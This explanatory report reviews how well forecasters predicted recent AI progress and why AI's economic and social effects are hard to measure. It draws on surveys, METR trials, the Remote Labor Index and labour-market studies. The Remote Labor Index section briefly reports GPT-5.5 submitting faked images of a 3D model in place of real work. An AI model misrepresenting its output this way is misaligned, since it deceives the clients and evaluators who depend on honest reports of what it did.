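Later surveys cover the recent, faster period. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a separate survey by AI Digest, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of results with forecasts by several groups and with Todd's own answers as a LEAP panellist. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The revenue figures are annualised.

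| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest respondents) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest respondents) | $30.4 billion |
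| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. About eight months later, Todd predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had predicted for the end of 2025. Todd was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The forecasts apparently depended more on who was asked than on when. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

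Even this group expected only about half the actual revenue. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error. The survey form gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the newer figure, but it actually grew 4.8 times. If anything, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was too high.

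According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of prominent predictions, gives a harsher assessment, with only one of its five settled forecasts having come true by September 2026. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The two accounts are compatible, since a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. Although the leaders' errors may look slight when measured in months, a six-month forecast that takes 18 months is wrong by a factor of three.

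### A famous open problem in mathematics

Forecasters made some of their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the median estimate was about 28 years too late.

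LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the reasoning of experts who answered a similar question in August and September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, about 4% a year, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were therefore close to the chance of a solution if AI made no difference.

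Others who gave low forecasts argued that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced the apparent solution about 20 months after he said this.

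A large minority of LEAP's experts were much less surprised than the median expert. A quarter gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that none have appeared. This is a fairly easy test, because a prediction of little change would have been right in the early years of most technologies. AI Digest's respondents did overestimate one social effect, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when only about 0.6% did. They also expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but it scored 80.9%.

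The best-known forecast to overestimate the speed of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent, far exceeding human ability, by the end of 2027. Most of its authors thought this would probably take longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, suggests reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

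Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* was published 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the progress it predicted for those 33 months would take 51 months, until mid-2029.

That percentage depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of the prediction, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

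A mistake in a published graph made part of the forecast ambiguous. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the forecast's overall grade to between 70% and 90%. It also recorded a clear miss on the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

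### How one report changed the AI Futures Project's dates

The project's authors also publish their own estimates, which have moved in both directions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for an intelligence explosion was 2028. By February 2026, he did not expect coding to be fully automated until 2029, and Eli Lifland expected this in the early 2030s.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used three methods to date the "Automated Coder", an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their favourite method extends the speed-up that AI already gives programmers. In its simplest version, the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

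**months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))**

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These figures give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The other rows keep the required speed-up at 20 but use different evidence that the authors discuss.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
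|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from surveys of Anthropic's staff) | November 2027 |
| 1.2 (upper figure from a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (lower figure from the same study) | 5 months | May 2030 |

METR thought its study's figures were too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Different defensible inputs change the forecast by two and a half years. After allowing for other considerations, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

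All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. From it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. If nobody deliberately slows development, all the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The authors also put the chance that AI will be able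 to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. A large revision is reasonable after seeing something the forecasters had considered very unlikely, provided the observation is sound, but METR's observation is imprecise. The figure of 1.7 is METR's central estimate, a doubling of the pace, divided by the 1.2 that this estimate implied without AI. The same calculation gives speed-ups from AI of 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

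Another weakness of the revised model is that its median date for a superhuman AI researcher, February 2027, comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. The authors kept only those that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and fewer than one in 25 simulations in Kokotajlo's version had been that fast. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up then had to grow more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors reached no strong conclusion about why their old model had failed.

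### Who still expects a longer wait?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the recent forecast revisions go in the right direction and that many are overdue reactions to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported, but worries that some people are now overreacting.

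Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Reaching expert level in other fields may require data that take time to collect, which METR's report does not address. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks, although Google DeepMind's own figures for research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. This would be hard to explain if AI's help with research determined which company led. Davidson draws a similar distinction but treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

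Larger panels expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question defined AGI as an AI on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

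Different definitions cannot explain this gap, since AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything is a higher standard than LEAP's AGI. LEAP's panel answered before METR's assessment appeared, so it may forecast earlier dates in its next survey. In the same survey, the panel's experts underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow, but forecasting one benchmark a few months ahead is a different task from judging how long it will take to overcome the last obstacles to AGI.

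### Choosing which trend to extend

Forecasters who agreed about past progress could still extrapolate from different periods of it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt gave three doubling times for METR's 50% time horizon. The table uses each one to project GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes forward 15 months, to November 2026.

| Trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
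|---|---|---|
| Longer historical trend | 210 days | 10 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 13 hours |
| 2025 | 135 days | 24 hours |

The best models can now reportedly finish tasks that take people about 40 hours. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but progress has been faster than even the fastest of the three trends.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons seem to have followed the older trend. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR first reported for the years since 2019. Applying METR's newer estimate of 4.3 months to the 80% horizon would have given almost six hours, and Todd predicted six. On earlier questions, Todd had also given the older trend too much weight. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster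 progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough compute for human-level AI. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that the estimates of spending and price-performance were close, but that Cotra assumed software efficiency would grow by 30% a year and it grew by about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra based the 30% figure mainly on OpenAI's study of AlexNet, but language models improved much faster than image recognition had.

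### Why going from 2% to 4% is a large step

Todd also misjudged low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but if ability improves steadily, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. A better measure of the step is the change in log-odds:

**log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))**

Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18. Going from 10% to 12% raises them by only 0.20, while going from 10% to 20% raises them by 0.81. Starting at 50%, an increase of 0.71 would take the score to 67%.

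Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, and ability keeps improving at the same rate. The table compares the S-curve with two simpler ways to project later scores.

| Time since the 2% score | Adding 2 points each half-year | Doubling each half-year | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 years | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 years | 14% | 128% | 60% |
| 4 years | 18% | 512% | 86% |

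A forecaster who adds two points every six months would expect the benchmark to take decades to max out. Doubling the score instead works well for a while, but eventually gives scores above the maximum.

The S-curve also has problems. On a benchmark of 300 questions, a score of 2% is six correct answers and 4% is twelve, so much of the difference could be luck. The curve may also level off below 100%. Together, all the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved only 87% of its problems, though some AI Digest respondents expected scores to rise quickly because they had reached the steep part of the curve.

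### Wording, slow feedback and shared opinions

Small changes in a question can change the forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked about automating every occupation instead, the median was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The median date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

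Readers can misinterpret a clear question too. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of the scenario. But an expert who was sure progress would be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". After criticism, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

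In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere explains why good forecasters can learn the wrong habits. People improve by checking their predictions, but questions about the distant future take years to settle, and predicting no change works well until something changes. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. There is an 82% chance that none will start in ten years, in which case a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

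Combining forecasts helps only with errors that people do not share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But if each forecaster's error has a typical size *s*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of:

**s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)**

If 100 forecasters make independent errors, their average is off by a tenth as much as one forecaster. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 71% as much, and adding more people barely helps. AI forecasters often read the same reports and defer to one another. For example, Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for coding partly follows the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. Forecasts also depend on who is selected to make them. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI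 than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

### A record from one fast period

Nearly all of these results come from 2022 to 2026, and many depend on the acceleration that began in 2024. Someone who always expects fast progress would have done well in those years without understanding why it was fast. If half of all such periods were fast, that person would have a 50% chance of being right about one period and a 3% chance of being right about five in a row.

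Forecasters who were right when progress was fast may therefore be wrong when it slows. When AI Digest opened its survey in late 2024, many people were asking whether progress had stalled. If it had, the most optimistic respondents would now have the worst scores. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but by August he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical trend.

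Forecasters' short-term accuracy has also been little help in judging who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy barely correlated with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

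## Why are effects on society harder to determine than capabilities?

To measure a capability, researchers need only a model and a test. Its effect on society also depends on how people use it and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't directly observe what would have happened, so they estimate it from a control group, a comparable set of people or firms without the technology. Such groups are getting hard to find.

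### From a capable model to an economic effect

A model that can do a task has little effect on the economy until several other things have happened.

| Step | Why it takes time | Why it is hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A model has to complete whole jobs, not just most of each job | Tests often leave out context that real work requires |
| Cost | The price has to fall below that of a person's work, including the cost of checking | Failures can cost more than the model does |
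| Adoption | Firms need budgets, training and access to their own data | Managers act on expectations as well as results |
| Reorganisation | Firms have to change roles and procedures | Faster work at one stage can overload the next |
| Response | Competitors copy what works, and governments write rules | It depends on decisions that nobody has made yet |

If each step took six months to two years and the steps happened in sequence, the total would be two and a half to ten years. In practice the steps overlap, but developers release new models every few months, so evidence about effects usually concerns models that are already out of date.

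Reliability is still a problem for the best models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. None met the standard for an employee. Someone still has to find out which parts of a model's work are wrong, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI saves 65% of the work.

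Reliability also affects cost. Suppose a person would charge *H* for a task, an AI attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the person does the whole task. Using AI then costs c + v + (1 − q)H on average, which is less than *H* only if:

**c + v < q × H**

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 took a set of benchmarks, the average task cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. If checking each result costs another $30, a model that succeeds 90% of the time saves money on tasks worth more than $63. At a 40% success rate, the task has to be worth more than $141.

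Even when AI saves time for individuals, their organisation may not benefit in proportion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers produced more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. A firm might solve this by hiring more reviewers, automating the reviews or accepting fewer changes, and each would affect employment differently.

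Competition determines who benefits. A firm that cuts its costs first can keep the savings as profit, but once its rivals do the same, prices fall and customers gain instead. As with chips, cheaper work may lead people to buy so much more of it that employment rises. Governments can also intervene. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes how US export controls stopped researchers partway through testing Claude Fable 5 on paid work in mid-2026.

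### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025, METR tested AI's effect on real work with 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Because the programmers listed the tasks first, access to AI could not affect which tasks were included.

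Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Earlier experiments had found that AI helped programmers finish 21% to 56% faster, but on artificial tasks. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for why AI had instead slowed programmers down in their study, and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were also large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and many unwritten rules. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its work. Some said that using AI took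 less effort, which may be why they did not notice that they were slower.

The trial is strong evidence that experienced users can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. It does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because the sample was only sixteen people, and someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot from the same tools.

### The control group that refused to work without AI

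METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results but warned that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original programmers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
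| New programmers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without.

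A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the last task from a trial, even a perfectly run trial of the other nine would show no saving.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but how much larger can't be determined from the programmers' reluctance alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made spending 20 hours on a task less attractive. Other measurements had become less reliable too. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One programmer did not finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to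 be done without AI.

The most enthusiastic users are the first to leave a control group, so a trial loses data on them just as AI becomes most useful to them. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to stay. Researchers could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join. The best time to set up a control group is before people depend on AI, but there is also the least effect to measure then.

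### What people report about their own gains

Surveys can do without a control group by asking people to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

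How much AI speeds up a task can differ from how much value it adds, because people choose different tasks when AI makes them faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it. Similarly, if the programmer in the trial would have left the 20-hour task undone without AI, the benefit is the value of the finished task, which may be less than the value of 18 hours of work.

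The survey's figures are much higher than those from the trials. A time saving of 18% means working 1.2 times as fast, and the largest saving in the confidence interval, 38%, means only 1.6 times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. The groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the earlier gap between perception and measurement is a good reason to doubt the survey.

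METR found other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The true gain for technical workers in early 2026 was probably positive, but neither the trial nor the survey shows whether it was closer to 1.2 or 2 times.

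### The Remote Labor Index

Another approach is to test whether AI can do complete paid jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects from professionals, most of them freelancers. The projects included architectural drawings, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals. Three human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

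| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In 2025, the agents often failed in basic ways. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the results, missing parts in 36%, and damaged or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported the 41.3% in the table, while three other recent models scored between 18% and 21%.

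Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back for correction. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times as much as its rivals. At a success rate of 16.1%, spending the full budget would save money only on projects worth more than $932 (150 ÷ 0.161), even before the cost of checking the results. At 41.3%, that threshold would fall to $363. The average project cost $633, so a rise in the success rate can turn AI from a loss into a saving for many clients within months.

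The index does not measure how much of all remote work AI could take over. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. They also made sure the instructions contained everything the worker needed, which an employee can rarely count on. Agents may also succeed mainly on cheaper projects. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total value of all the projects.

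Checking the work is also expensive. When researchers used AI in place of the human evaluators, it overestimated the success of newer models by a factor of 2.5 to 3. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself. 新智元 also notes that on these projects, unlike in programming, the time a job takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. This is another reason not to apply METR's time horizons to work in general.

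### From tasks to economic growth

Economists often estimate AI's effect on the economy by adding up its effects on individual tasks:

**productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them**

The share is weighted by spending, so that a task counts for more if the economy spends more on it. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to predict AI's effect over the next ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, sets out the calculation. About 20% of tasks in the United States were exposed to language models, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 30% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving would be 15%:

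**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%**

That is about 0.07% a year. The multiplication is reasonable, but the result is only as accurate as its inputs, which described the technology of the time. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not of language models. The table changes the inputs one after another, using invented values.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
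|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| AI becomes cheaper | 20% | 80% | 15% | 2.4% |
| AI can also do more tasks | 50% | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| AI also saves more on each task | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% |

Each change in the table is at most a factor of 3.5, but together they multiply the gain by 23. Someone who has followed the recent rise in the Remote Labor Index could defend any of these rows.

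Erdil's main objection is that forecasters tend to assume future AI will do today's tasks better and more cheaply, when most of the gains may come from tasks AI cannot do yet. A 2016 article listing what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. The formula also leaves out entirely new products, because it gives no weight to tasks nobody pays for today. If such products added 5% to output without replacing anything else, that alone would be seven times Acemoglu's total.

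### The case for explosive growth, and the reply

Some economists think AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it does now. At present, investing in more machines gives diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. If AI and robots could do every job, machines could produce more machines without needing more people. Output would then be proportional to the total stock of machines:

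**growth rate = output per dollar of machines × share reinvested − share that wears out**

Suppose that each year, every $100 of machines produces $40 of output, their owners reinvest half of it, and 10% of the machines wear out. The economy grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. At 3%, roughly the recent rate for the world, doubling would take about 23 years. If AI also improves the machines, output per dollar rises and growth keeps accelerating.

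The usual reply is that AI will not be able to do every job, and that the work left to people will limit growth, as it does in AI research. Suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, AI makes a share *s* of the work *x* times as fast, and people can move freely to the remaining tasks. Then:

**output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/x)**

| Share of work AI can do | Output if AI is 10 times as fast | Output if AI is instant |
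|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If half of all work is automated, the first tenfold improvement in AI raises output by 82%, and the next by only 9%. By then the automated tasks are so cheap that making them cheaper adds little to output. The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in the 1960s, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. Artificial light, by contrast, has become thousands of times cheaper to produce, and people now spend very little of their income on it.

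The formula probably overstates the problem, because people can often replace things that remain expensive. A family might choose a cheap AI tutor over a human one, even if the human is slightly better. High wages in the remaining jobs would also encourage firms to automate them. But some bottlenecks may persist because of law or preference, such as when people insist on a human judge. The tasks that the Remote Labor Index leaves out, such as dealing with clients, coordinating a team and manual work, are plausible candidates for lasting bottlenecks.

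The disagreement is therefore mostly about the last few per cent of tasks. According to the table, if AI is fast enough, a rise from 90% to 99% in the share of work it can do matters far more than a rise from 50% to 90%. Evidence from the first half of the process is of little use for predicting how it will end.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Changes in total output are still too small to distinguish between the lower estimates. Statistical agencies routinely revise annual growth figures by more than 0.07 percentage points, so nobody could detect the effect Acemoglu estimates, or even one several times as large, in the data. AI companies' revenue is easier to observe, but it doesn't measure how much their customers gain.

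In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on AI and office careers. Its main finding, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

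The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the fall in employment. Interest rates rose, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing also suggests other causes, at least for the initial decline, because employment began to fall a month after the release of GPT-4, and only about 5% of US firms used AI the following winter.

This study uses the old trend as its control group, so its result is sensitive to that trend. The gap is 4.5% of the expected number of jobs. Lowering the assumed growth of white-collar employment without AI by two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 would eliminate it. Slower population growth makes that lower rate plausible. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, cites an estimate by two Federal Reserve economists that the country needs fewer than 10,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady in 2026, the lowest figure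 in at least 65 years. However, demographics do not easily explain why office jobs fell while other jobs grew.

Entry-level jobs provide somewhat better evidence, because the researchers could compare industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed across the wider economy. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised the research, reports that people aged 22 to 25 were finding jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate, though this was only marginally significant. If the pattern is real, young graduates have the most to lose. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, 63% of graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial occupations, compared with 17% of people their age without a degree.

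*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, reached a different conclusion. It compared occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude heavily with those where they do not, before and after 2023. Across 321 occupations, it found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations with heavy use. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, while the highest-paid saw no significant change.

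This design controls for anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The lack of an employment effect is therefore some evidence that other causes explain part of the white-collar gap. But the data end in 2025, before much of the recent improvement in AI. The wage result may instead reflect low-paid workers' wages returning to normal after rising unusually fast following the pandemic. And if people who cannot find office work move into other occupations, the comparison group changes too.

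New kinds of work are harder to count than lost jobs. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that standard statistics can miss jobs created by new technologies. Early data may therefore make the overall effect on employment look worse than it is.

Predictions for the next few years differ widely. In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range from 6 million to 16 million that depends largely on how quickly firms adopt automation. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years*, describes Anthropic's published scenarios for three levels of disruption. Losing one in five white-collar jobs would mean losing about 6.4 million jobs, more than four times the gap in the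 Burning Glass report. Even if AI caused that whole gap, the current data would be compatible with most of these predictions.

### One persuasive model, two very different effects

Social effects outside the economy can depend just as much on how people use AI. Many experiments have found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, but in most of them the researchers paid participants to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effects of more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

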